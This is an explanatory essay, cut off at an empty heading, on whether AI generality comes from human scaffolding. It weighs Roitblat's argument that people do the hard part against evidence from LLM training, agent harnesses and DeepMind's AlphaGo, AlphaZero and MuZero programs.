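# Does AI Generality Depend on Human Scaffolding? Machines Compared with People Who Learn from Culture

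## What the question asks

In artificial intelligence, generality is the range of different tasks that a system can do or learn to do, including tasks nobody prepared it for. For most of the field's history, each program had one use, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Now a system built on a single large language model (a program that learns to predict and produce text) can write software, search the web, operate computers and help with open problems in mathematics. Some critics credit this range to the people who supplied the text, designed the network, set the goals and wrote the surrounding software. Others answer that a person who grew up without language, schooling or inherited techniques would not be very general either.

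OpenAI already speaks of generality as something it has reached. When the company released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fast Company Middle East, *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*). OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". ARC Prize Foundation, which builds reasoning tests for AI, defines it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Because the first definition concerns work and the second concerns learning, a system could meet only one of them.

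### Skill and generality

Skill at one task does not prove generality, and chess is the usual example. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that winning at chess would require general intelligence. The programs that later beat the best players won by searching a tree of moves and counter-moves, and they could do little else. Solving many problems does not prove generality either. Herbert Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, gives the example of a pocket calculator, which can solve a nearly unlimited number of problems, all of the same type.

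Preparation also matters. If two students get the same exam mark, one after three years of tuition and the other after a week with the textbook, they have shown equal skill, but most teachers would expect the second to cope better with an unfamiliar subject. ARC Prize Foundation similarly treats general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that a system was not specifically designed or trained for, so its ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions. The leading models scored below 1% on these games in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September.

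OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the best results to date in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. This wide range of skills is some evidence of generality. The strength of that evidence depends on how much specific preparation went into each skill, which outsiders cannot tell from the scores.

### How a general model is made and run

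A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units connected to each other. Each connection has a numerical strength that training can change, and these strengths are the model's parameters. Before training, the parameters are random and the output is gibberish, but engineers have already decided how many layers there are, how the units connect, and how to cut text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that the network processes.

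In pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the actual next token had probability *p*, the error is −log *p*. A probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so the penalty is heavy when the network had nearly ruled out the actual token. Gradient descent then works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes that change.

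This step repeats over an enormous body of text. OpenAI's public summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra lists more than 10 trillion tokens in many languages, and the training took more than 100,000 specialised chips, according to Fast Company Middle East. Other models generate some of the text used in training. Anthropic's system card for its Claude Opus 5 model, the document on capabilities and safety that accompanies the release, lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is material generated by other models.

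Pretraining produces a program that continues text. Given a question, it may write three more, since lists of questions are common on the web. Further training turns it into an assistant. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it towards those that score well. In one common version, the score comes from human feedback. People mark the better of two answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and training shifts the language model towards answers with a high predicted score. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms to choose between answers and probe for bad behaviour. It also trains its models towards the values in a written document, Claude's constitution.

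In another version, the score comes from a verifier, a program or rule that automatically checks whether an answer is right, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against a set of tests. The model makes many attempts at a problem, often with long intermediate reasoning, and training makes the successful kind more probable. People don't write the reasoning or mark each attempt, but they do choose the kinds of problem and decide what counts as a pass.

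The finished model takes in text and outputs more text, and it retains nothing between calls. To get work out of it, engineers surround it with a harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes this as "the software scaffolding around a model", made up of a loop, tools, management of the text the model receives, and guardrails. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* uses the word similarly. Suppose a user wants a bug fixed. The harness sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model outputs a command to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to a record of the exchange and sends the whole record back. The model outputs an edit, the harness applies it and runs the tests, and the loop continues until the model's output contains no command.

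### Four kinds of human contribution

People contribute to this process at many points. Their contributions can be grouped by function into four kinds, each with at least a partial counterpart in human life.

| Kind | Example for a model | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Web pages, books and code for pretraining | Speech, books and demonstrations from other people |
| Design (architecture and representation) | The arrangement of layers; the cutting of text into tokens | The inherited structure of the brain; the alphabet and decimal numerals |
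| Goals and evaluation | The choice of next-token prediction as the training task; the tests that pass or fail a program | The exercises that a teacher sets and marks |
| Help while running | A prompt, a memory folder, a web browser | A calculator, a notebook, a colleague |

Scaffolding is sorted by function, so the same object can count as different kinds. A worked solution to an equation is data when it is in the pretraining text, and help while running when a user pastes it into a prompt. The workers' choices between answers are literally data, but they belong with evaluation because they serve as marks. Developers can adjust each kind separately. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI attributes the model's better behaviour partly to the composition of the pretraining data and partly to the grading during reinforcement learning. Help while running can improve performance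 without any change to the model. Anthropic reports that on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of searching for information, a folder for saving and rereading notes raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60.4% to 67.2%.

Roitblat, who argues that people do the hard part, lists seventeen human contributions to such models and only one by the machine, adjusting parameters. Of the seventeen, nine are design, five are goals and evaluation, two are help while the model runs (the prompt, and settings such as how random the output is), and one is data. The tally is a poor guide to how much each kind of contribution matters, since the single entry for data covers trillions of tokens. It also omits tools and memory, which now contribute a good deal to what these models can do.

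The human column matches the machine column unevenly. Design fits worst, because evolution, not people, produced the human brain. Evolution also gave infants priors (a prior is anything present in a system or an animal before it learns from experience), such as the expectation that objects persist when out of sight. Yet one part of engineers' design work, choosing a representation, does have a cultural parallel, because a child who learns long division relies on a notation that other people worked out. Goals differ in another way, since a child is born with hunger, pain and curiosity, while a network has no measure of success until engineers write one. Children also collect some data that nobody prepared, as when a toddler repeatedly drops a spoon.

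### Two meanings of scaffolding

Psychologists used the word "scaffolding" long before AI engineers did. In *The role of tutoring in problem solving*, Wood, Bruner and Ross (1976) studied how a tutor taught children aged three, four and five to build a wooden pyramid puzzle that was at first too hard for them. The tutor handled the parts the child couldn't yet do, so the child could concentrate on the rest.

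In *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, the education researcher Roy Pea (2004) treats "fading", the withdrawal of support, as part of the definition of scaffolding. The tutor keeps checking what the child can do, adjusts the help and finally stops. A parent who kept helping after that would seem strange. Pea calls support that stays distributed intelligence, because the achievement is spread over a person, tools and other people. His plainest examples are stairs and aeroplanes, since nobody expects a passenger to learn to fly unaided. He suspected that much educational software also provided this lasting kind of support. Pupils filled in its templates with the vocabulary of science, but he saw no data on what they could do without the templates. He compared this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding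 to subtle cues from its owner.

Sherin, Reiser and Edelson, in the same issue of the journal, argued against requiring fading, and Pea himself wondered whether insisting on it was "somewhat Puritanical" when the tools are always available.

AI engineers adopted the word "scaffolding" without the expectation that the support will fade. Some parts of a harness may stay for good, such as a step that asks the user to confirm an action that is hard to undo. Other parts become unnecessary. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in at once, so engineers added periodic resets to the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer finished early, and the resets had become "dead weight". This looks like fading, except that a new model replaced the one that needed help, whereas a tutored child learns to manage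 alone.

Support that starts outside a learner or system can later become part of it. In chain-of-thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. ARC Prize Foundation recounts that outside researchers first used this method with GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into its model o1. Pea summarises a similar process in children, described by the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, in which they first take part in an activity with others and later carry it on in their own heads. Scaffolding in the broad sense, support from others that lets a learner or system do what it could not do alone, covers all these cases, but whether the support fades has to be established for each one.

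### Origin, need and reach

Disputes about borrowed ability tend to confuse three questions: where an ability came from, whether it still needs the support, and whether it extends beyond what people supplied. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. A woman who learned to read at school owes the ability to her teachers and the inventors of the alphabet, but she can now read without their help, including books on subjects her teachers had never heard of. A man who invents his own filing system and cannot find his papers without it created the ability himself but still depends entirely on a support. A parrot that has learned one phrase can repeat it without prompting but cannot say anything else.

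Each question also calls for its own kind of evidence. The natural way to test for continuing need is to remove the support and compare the results. Pea asks for independent evidence that a learner cannot do the task unaided before anyone explains a success by scaffolding. Removing support is easy with a harness, because an engineer can switch off a tool and run the same model again. Pretraining cannot be switched off in this way, because its effects are spread through the parameters. To find out what a system could do without human text, researchers have to train a different one from the start. They may not run the equivalent experiment on people, because it would mean raising a child without language.

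Reach is the hardest to establish. The demanding version, which the AI researcher François Chollet calls developer-aware generalization, concerns situations that neither the system nor its developers had met before. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quoted Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude Fable 5.2 was substantially better than earlier Claude models at controlling physical robots, even on tasks for which it had never explicitly been trained. Robots under its control solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. But a model that never practiced with a robot may still have been pretrained on a great deal of text about robot arms, bottle caps and puzzle cubes. Judging how far the ability reaches past what people supplied would first require finding the relevant text, which is very hard in a collection of trillions of tokens.

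## The argument that people do the hard part

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Many people have answered her, including Alan Turing, who compared a programmed machine to a taught pupil.

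Lovelace's wording no longer fits the machines. Her longest example, a program for the Bernoulli numbers (a sequence of fractions that turns up in many formulas), set out every operation in order. Nobody can do that for recognising a face or translating a paragraph, so engineers train a network, which ends up performing steps that nobody wrote. A modern critic therefore has to find the human contribution elsewhere. Roitblat, a data scientist, argues that people decide what the problem is, how to express it in numbers and what counts as success, and leave the machine only a routine search. He calls this dependence anthropogenic debt. He does not think general AI is impossible, but he thinks a system would first have to create its own representations and its own standards of success.

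### Two kinds of problem

Roitblat starts from a distinction that he takes from Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

- There is a definite test for any proposed solution.
- A framework, which he called a problem space, can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
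- The space also represents the permitted moves.
- Any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem fits into such a space.
- If the problem involves acting on the world, the solver's account of what each action does is accurate.
- All of this takes a practicable amount of computation.

A sliding-tile puzzle has all six. An ill-structured problem, such as Roitblat's example of climate change, lacks some of them. People could take carbon out of the atmosphere or put less in, and Venice could build flood barriers or raise the city, but nobody can list all the possible moves in advance or be certain afterwards that a measure worked. Roitblat grants that climate change may be too hard for any machine, but points out that ordinary people face smaller problems of the same sort every day.

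Roitblat argues that AI has succeeded only with well-structured problems. When engineers apply it to any other kind, a person first simplifies the problem until it has a clear start, clear moves and a clear goal, and solving the simplified problem may not solve the original. He compares this to Einstein's *E* = *mc*². Anyone who passed school algebra can solve the equation for *m*, but formulating it required a new idea of what mass and energy are.

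Roitblat draws a second distinction, between path problems and insight problems, in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, an article adapted from his 2020 book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*. In a path problem, the solver is given a start, a goal and a set of tools, and can usually tell whether it is getting closer, which most machine learning depends on. In an insight problem, the solver has to find a useful way of looking at the problem, and may see no progress until it is nearly solved. For example, a drawer holds black and brown socks in the ratio five to four. How many must you take out to be certain of a matching pair? Many educated people start working with the ratio, which is irrelevant because, with two colours, any three socks include a pair.

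### What people supply

Roitblat uses a formula from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos to argue that the machine contributes little: learning = representation + evaluation + optimization. *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* presents Domingos's formula as a guide to the thousands of available learning algorithms and defines its terms for classifiers, programs that assign an input to a class (such as "spam" or "not spam"). The formula applies to a language model as follows.

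| Term | Meaning | In a language model | Who supplies it, according to Roitblat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | The set of programs that the learner could possibly end up with | The layers and connections; the cutting of text into tokens | People |
| Evaluation | The score that separates good programs from bad ones | The error on the next token; human ratings | People |
| Optimization | The search for the program with the best score | Gradient descent | People choose the method and the machine runs it |

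This explains the seventeen-to-one count in his list of contributions.

Roitblat's main historical example is chess. Somebody, perhaps the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in 1946 or the mathematician Claude Shannon in 1950, represented the game as a tree in which every position is a fork and every legal move is a branch. Computers could then choose a move by choosing a branch. The remaining progress came from better search algorithms and faster machines, but Roitblat considers the achievement to be the change of representation, which a person made.

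He says the same about neural networks. Researchers knew early on how to train a network with a single layer. They also knew that a network with several layers could solve harder problems, but they had no way to train one until the invention of backpropagation, which adjusts each parameter in proportion to its share of the error. Several people arrived at this method over the years. Reinforcement learning needed human help too. TechTalks' *Why AI can’t solve unknown problems* (2021), a review of Roitblat's book, reports that the designers of OpenAI Five, which mastered the video game Dota 2, simplified the rules, for instance by cutting the number of playable characters.

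Roitblat argues that finished models also depend on people. In 2024 Goh and colleagues compared the diagnoses of a language model working alone with those of doctors, some of whom could consult the model. The researchers had spent a lot of time refining the prompt for the model alone, while the doctors wrote their own in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the study measured the difference between good and bad prompts, and that the person who wrote the prompt supplied the extra intelligence. He is right that the comparison was uneven, but the difference in results shows only how much the better prompt added. The model still had to produce a diagnosis from either prompt, and the difference doesn't measure that contribution.

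He compares the situation to someone who drives to within a few feet of a marathon's finish line and walks across it, which nobody would call running a marathon.

### The checkerboard

The mutilated checkerboard puzzle best shows what Roitblat thinks is missing. An ordinary board has 64 squares, 32 black and 32 red, and 32 dominoes can cover it if each is the size of two squares. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left after two diagonally opposite corners, both red, are cut off.

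The sizes match, since 31 dominoes of two squares each cover 62 squares. One way to find out whether they can cover the board is a brute-force search, which means laying dominoes one after another and backing up whenever no further domino fits, until a covering appears or the arrangements run out. Roitblat notes that a complete board has more than 12 million coverings, which suggests how long the search could be. A person could not do it by hand, though a computer might.

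The other way is to look at the colours. Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so each domino covers one black square and one red. Thirty-one dominoes would cover 31 of each. The cut board has 32 black squares and 30 red, so the dominoes can't cover it.

Both methods give the right answer, but the colouring argument applies far more widely. On a ten-by-ten board with the same two corners missing, there are 98 squares and 49 dominoes. A brute-force search has to start again, with many more arrangements to search. The colouring argument only requires a new count, 50 squares of one colour and 48 of the other, and mathematicians use the same trick on many other tiling problems. A system that found the colouring argument for itself would therefore have a general method, rather than just the answer for one board that a search provides.

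The puzzle also shows that an insight problem can look well-structured. It has a start, legal moves and a clear goal, but it lacks Simon's fourth mark, because a space made up of domino positions cannot represent the useful fact about colour.

Roitblat quotes an image from a 1990 paper by Craig Kaplan and Simon. Someone looking for a diamond in a huge dark room can grope along the floor, or stop and look for the light switch. Roitblat says current AI can do either, but it cannot change from one to the other unless its designers built in both.

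*What makes an insight problem?* recounts how Kaplan and Simon instead explained people's performance on the checkerboard as ordinary information processing, in which solvers use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to narrow the search. If they were right, insight is also a search, through ways of representing the problem. But the paper calls their work an exception. It says such accounts have generally failed to explain insight, and cites this failure as an argument that insight is a special process. People's insights also depend on what they already know. Chess players solve this puzzle more often than other people because they are used to thinking about the colours of squares.

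### A designer does the abstraction

Roitblat's most detailed example of a person doing the machine's work is a program for Bongard problems. Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, devised 100 of these visual puzzles in the 1960s. Each has six drawings on the left that share some feature and six on the right that lack it, and the solver must identify the feature. In an easy one, the left side has triangles and the right side has quadrilaterals. The feature can be any visible property or relation, so there is no complete list of possible answers.

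Kharagorgiev (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems With Deep Learning*, made the task manageable in several steps. He dropped the requirement to state a rule. His program received five labelled drawings from each side and had to assign the two remaining drawings to their correct sides. He trained a small neural network to sort a million artificial pictures, each of a single geometrical shape, into 24 classes that he had chosen. He then reduced every puzzle drawing to 1,050 yes-or-no entries, one for each detector in the network's later layers. Each entry recorded whether its detector had responded strongly anywhere in the drawing, so the position of a shape didn't matter. The program then looked for a single entry that was the same in all five left-hand drawings and the opposite in all five right-hand ones. It kept the entry only if the two test drawings also differed on it, because he knew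 that they came from opposite sides.

The program answered 47 of the 232 puzzles and got 41 of those right, where guessing would get about half right. It left about four in five of the puzzles unanswered.

Roitblat concludes that the system's intelligence comes largely from Kharagorgiev himself, and for this program that seems mostly fair. Bongard problems are hard because the rule could be anything, and Kharagorgiev removed that difficulty before giving the program any puzzles. He was open about this and claimed success only for the simplified form. Whether Roitblat's conclusion also applies to language models depends on whether their designers simplify the tasks in the same way, and nobody prepares a language model separately for each question users type in.

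### The argument as premises

Roitblat does not number his steps, but they amount to five premises and a conclusion.

1. A generally intelligent system can handle the full range of problems that people handle, including ill-structured ones, from noticing the problem to checking the answer.
2. In today's systems, people turn ill-structured problems into well-structured ones by supplying the representation and the evaluation.
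3. Doing so is the hard part of solving a problem. What is left for the machine, adjusting parameters, is simple.
4. Adjusting parameters cannot produce a new representation, and insight problems require one.
5. When a model does give an insightful answer, some person had already published it.

Therefore today's models are not generally intelligent, and people deserve most of the credit for what the models do.

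The standard in the opening premise comes from a 1958 speech by Simon and Allen Newell, who spoke of the range of problems "to which the human mind has been applied", a range that humanity covers collectively. Simon's 1973 paper describes how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords settled the speed, range and armour, and some fourteen departments worked out the details, each with a fairly well-structured piece of the job. The engineer who positioned the propeller shafts did not frame the overall problem, and nobody would call him unintelligent for that. Roitblat can reply that the engineer could frame a problem of his own when he needed to. If the premise requires only that ability, it survives, but then the fact that people usually frame a model's problems isn't enough to show that the model couldn't.

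The premise that people do the structuring draws on Simon's distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems, but Simon used it for nearly the opposite purpose. His 1973 paper argues that no real boundary separates the two, and that AI would need no fundamentally new mechanisms to handle ill-structured problems. Simon thought even chess, which Roitblat treats as a model of good structure, is well-structured only for a single move, because over a whole game the opponent's replies keep changing the problem.

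Simon's main example was an architect who starts with little more than a family's needs and a budget. The architect has no test yet for a good design and no list of permitted materials. But thinking about heating reminds the architect of the lowest winter temperature, and thinking about a frame reminds the architect of the kinds of roof it can carry. At any moment the architect is working on a small, clear problem, which changes as more knowledge comes to mind. Simon believed that a program could work in the same way if it alternated between a problem solver and a very large store of knowledge. He and John Hayes had already built a program that did a little of the structuring by reading puzzle instructions in English and turning them into input for the General Problem Solver, an early AI program.

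Simon's programs lacked the very large store of knowledge. A language model pretrained on trillions of tokens, inside a harness that keeps feeding results back to it, looks quite like the system he sketched. We should discount his optimism, though. In the 1958 speech, he and Newell expected machines to match the range of the human mind "in a visible future", but by the end of the 1960s most researchers had retreated to narrow problems.

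### Is setting up the problem the same as solving it?

Simon thought the claim that structuring is the real problem solving had some merit. He accepted that much of the effort goes into structuring a problem and only a fraction into solving what is left. But he and Newell argued that if structuring were all of it, someone who received a series of similar tasks would face a problem only with the first, since the same structure would serve for the others. In practice, the twentieth algebra exercise on a page can still be hard.

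The reply applies even more strongly to a learning rule. The inventors of backpropagation worked out how to train a network with many layers, but they did not solve the problem of translating Finnish or finding the fault in a particular program, and they could not have solved either by inspecting their rule. Most of Roitblat's seventeen entries are similarly general. Engineers fix the number of layers, the activation functions and the optimization method before any user arrives, and the same choices serve millions of different requests. Only a few entries, chiefly the prompt and the selection of the problem, belong to a particular task. A user who has to explain in the prompt how to see the problem, for example by writing "count the colours", has done much of the work of solving it, and far more than a user who only describes the board and the dominoes.

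Roitblat's best answer is that people supply the text as well as the learning rule, and he thinks that models succeed by paraphrasing that text. This makes his argument depend more on the data than on the design, and it requires that the text already contained the solutions. His account of training covers text prediction and feedback from human raters, but it leaves out reinforcement learning with a verifier, where the model rather than people produces the successful attempts.

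Domingos, whose formula Roitblat uses, sees the division of labour differently. He agrees that a learner cannot start from nothing. If a program must learn a rule with 100 yes-or-no inputs from a million examples, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰. The examples cover less than one part in 10²⁴ of them, and without further assumptions the program could only guess at the rest. But Domingos says that very general assumptions, such as that similar cases usually belong to the same class, often suffice. He calls learning a lever that turns a little knowledge into a lot, and compares it to farming, where the farmer supplies seeds and nutrients and nature does most of the work. His point about assumptions also holds for animals, people and every other learner, so the need for some built-in assumptions cannot be what separates machine learning from human learning.

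### "Only" adjusting parameters

The phrase "parameter adjustment" describes the operation accurately but is misleading about the result, because adjusting parameters can change the procedure a network carries out. For example, a single unit of a neural network might take two inputs, *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if *ax* + *by* is greater than *t*, and otherwise 0. The parameters are *a*, *b* and *t*. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *t* = 1.5, the unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". Lowering *t* to 0.5 makes the same unit compute "or", without any change to its design.

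The design still sets limits. No values of *a*, *b* and *t* make this unit compute "exactly one of the two". That would require *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*, so that either input alone is enough, and *t* ≥ 0, so that two zeros give 0. But then *a* + *b* > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so the unit also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Adding a second layer removes this limit, because a unit there can combine the outputs of an "or" unit and a "not and" unit.

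Roitblat is right about such limits but concludes too much from them. In the book, as TechTalks quotes it, he denies that deep networks learn their own representations because "the structure of the network determines what representations it can derive from its inputs". The structure does limit the possible representations, but which of them the network derives depends on training. For example, Roitblat counts the representation of words as tokens and vectors among the human contributions. In a language model, each token corresponds to a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Engineers decide how to split the text into tokens and how long each vector is, but training sets the numbers.

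His own Bongard example supports the same conclusion. Kharagorgiev chose the 24 classes of shape but did not write the 1,050 detectors. In the puzzle with triangles and quadrilaterals, six detectors separated the ten labelled drawings, and of these only detector 731 also told the two test drawings apart. Bongard wrote that the main purpose of learning is to find a set of features that separates the two groups, and that the rule then follows almost automatically. Kharagorgiev remarks that training his network had created that set. Roitblat calls representation in many ways the most crucial part of designing a learning system, and in this example a person supplied only some of the representation.

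The argument also tends to conflate two problems. The first is the training problem of finding parameters that reduce the error, which is well-structured because engineers made it so. The second is whatever problem a user later gives the trained model, which may be as ill-structured as planning a funeral. Gradient descent solved the training problem step by step, but we can learn little from this about how the resulting program handles the user's problem. Natural selection is also a simple process with one criterion, and it produced brains that can plan a funeral.

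This weakens the runner comparison too. A runner who takes a car skips a distance that a person could have run, but people could not have done the machine's part by hand, because nobody knows how to write those billions of parameters. Domingos says a main reason to use machine learning is that it is often feasible where manual programming is not. So the simplicity of gradient descent is no reason to rule out that a trained model produces new representations when it needs them, although this doesn't prove that it does.

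### A prediction that evidence can settle

Roitblat says that models can report the colouring argument because people have described it on the web, but that they would not be able to solve insight problems that have no known answer. This is the most useful claim in the paper because evidence could show it to be false.

The prediction needs care because the term "insight problem" is loose. Roitblat says that a step-by-step procedure generally cannot solve such problems, or can solve them only very tediously, so people could reclassify a problem after a machine solves it. Something like this happened with chess, which seemed to need general intelligence until tree search succeeded at it. Roitblat has a fair reason for the change of mind, since the method was special-purpose and success alone does not show how a problem was solved. Even so, the prediction can be tested properly only if people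 agree beforehand that a problem needs a new representation and nobody puts that representation in the prompt.

Open problems in mathematics are the obvious candidates, and AI systems have since solved some of them. On Simon's analysis, these problems are partly well structured and partly ill structured. A mechanical proof checker provides a definite test, which is a mark of a well-structured problem. But the proof of a hard theorem may depend on an analogy or concept from outside the original problem space, and Simon thought that ingenuity generally meant leaving that space for the wider world of ill-structured problems. A model that found such a proof unaided would have supplied a representation that Roitblat says only people can supply, although people would still have chosen the theorem and provided the checker.

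## What happens when human input is removed from training

If people supply the hard part of an AI system's ability, a system trained without some of their contribution should do much worse. Between 2015 and 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built four game-playing programs that come close to testing this. Each program after the first was built without something that people had supplied to the previous one. Other researchers have since run similar tests on language models and on small networks that solve visual puzzles. None of these tests is perfectly controlled, because the designers usually also made other improvements.

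### Go without human games

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can search every continuation. AlphaGo, the program described in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), narrowed the search with two neural networks. A policy network picked out promising moves, and a value network estimated who would win from a given position.

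AlphaGo's designers first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server, until it predicted the player's next move 57% of the time. They then had it play earlier versions of itself and adjusted it towards the moves that won. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

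AlphaGo's value network learned poorly from human games. It memorised their outcomes, so its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Training it instead on positions from 30 million self-play games brought both errors to about 0.23. For suggesting moves, however, the network trained only to imitate people worked better inside the search than the stronger network that had also been trained by self-play. The designers guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of good moves.

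Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, then removed the human games altogether. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, began with random parameters and played both sides of every game. In each position it ran a tree search, exploring possible continuations with the network as a guide. The search produced a probability π for each move, based on how often it had explored that move, and these probabilities were usually better than the network's own first guess, *p*. At the end of the game the outcome *z* was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the parameters θ to reduce

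(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²

where *v* is the network's forecast of the outcome, the sum runs over the possible moves and *c* is a small constant. The first term shrinks as the forecast gets closer to the real result, and the second as the network's guesses get closer to what the search found. The last term discourages very large parameters. A better network made the next searches better, which in turn gave the network better moves to learn from.

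After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 of Google's AI chips, while the older program had used 48. To see what human games would have added, the designers trained the same kind of network to predict expert moves. That network played better at first and remained the better predictor of professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. After 40 days and 29 million games, a second, larger AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had the same architecture, learning algorithm and search, but it started from human games and used hand-made features.

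Neither comparison isolates the effect of the human games. The network that predicted expert moves was not trained by self-play, and Master differed from Zero in its features as well as its data. Still, the two results together make it unlikely that top-level Go depends on human examples. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. It found standard corner sequences that professionals play and later preferred previously unknown variants, but it learned to handle "ladders", a kind of capture that beginners meet early, only late in training.

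### One method, three games

AlphaGo Zero still relied on the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. Chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) lack this symmetry, since pawns only move forward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a single algorithm that learned all three games without using symmetry. The researchers kept the same settings for each game, except that they scaled the amount of random exploration to the typical number of legal moves.

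| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The training times are short because 5,000 chips generated the games in parallel. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs with extensive hand-coded knowledge of their games. Stockfish examined 70 million chess positions a second, while AlphaZero examined only 80,000.

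DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, though, and as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. The training method was general, but each network it produced specialized in one game. People also had to describe each game to the method. For chess, the designers encoded every move as one of 4,672 combinations of a starting square and a type of movement. The choice of encoding mattered little, since training with a plain list of moves was only slightly slower and gave almost the same final result.

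### What stayed built in

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, wrote that their technique was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", and the paper said that the program started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus disagreed. His *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in formats for representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. But DeepMind's engineers, several of whom knew Go very well, gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, the tree search, the board's symmetries, and convolutional layers, which let a network recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board.

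DeepMind disclosed some of the human input in the AlphaGo Zero paper, which lists what someone would have to replace before the program could learn another game of the same type, including the rules, scoring system and board shape. Tree search is not on the list, because it would also work for the other game.

The paper's measurements support Marcus's point that design matters. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without the search, the trained network was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. On identical training data, a newer type of layer in the network added over 600 points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master, which used human games, was rated 327 points lower than AlphaGo Zero. In Go, at least, people's designs seem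 to have contributed far more to the programs' strength than their games did.

Marcus adds that this built-in knowledge was in some ways more specific than anything people are born with. Nobody is born knowing the rules of Go, and a human player can switch to a board of another size, or try to lose on purpose, without relearning the game. He also writes that DeepMind had not removed as much human knowledge as it claimed, and was unlikely to do as well if it removed that much.

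DeepMind's next program went against that forecast. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took the rules out of the search. AlphaZero had used them there to work out the position after each imagined move, to list the legal replies and to recognise the end of the game. The new program, MuZero, used three learned functions instead:

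- One turns the observed board or screen into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers.
- Another takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and predicts the next hidden state and any points scored.
- The third takes a hidden state and predicts which actions are promising and how well the game will go.

Training compared these predictions with the results of the search and of the real game. Nothing forced the hidden state to resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same algorithm also learned 57 Atari games and beat the previous best system in 42 of them. Marcus had expected that a system covering both board games and Atari would probably need more built-in machinery than systems built for only one of them.

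MuZero's training still used some knowledge of the rules. The game environment supplied the legal moves in the current position and the result of each game. The network also received the last 100 positions in chess, compared with eight in Go and shogi, because its designers knew that a chess game is a draw after 50 moves by each side without progress and wanted the network to predict draws correctly.

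Marcus's more general warning also still applies to MuZero. He argued that if a small amount of built-in machinery succeeds in one category of tasks, we can conclude only that it may be enough for that category. All of MuZero's tasks were games with a clear score and unlimited practice. It had 20 billion frames of experience for each Atari game, more than ten years of continuous play.

### Hand-built knowledge against computation

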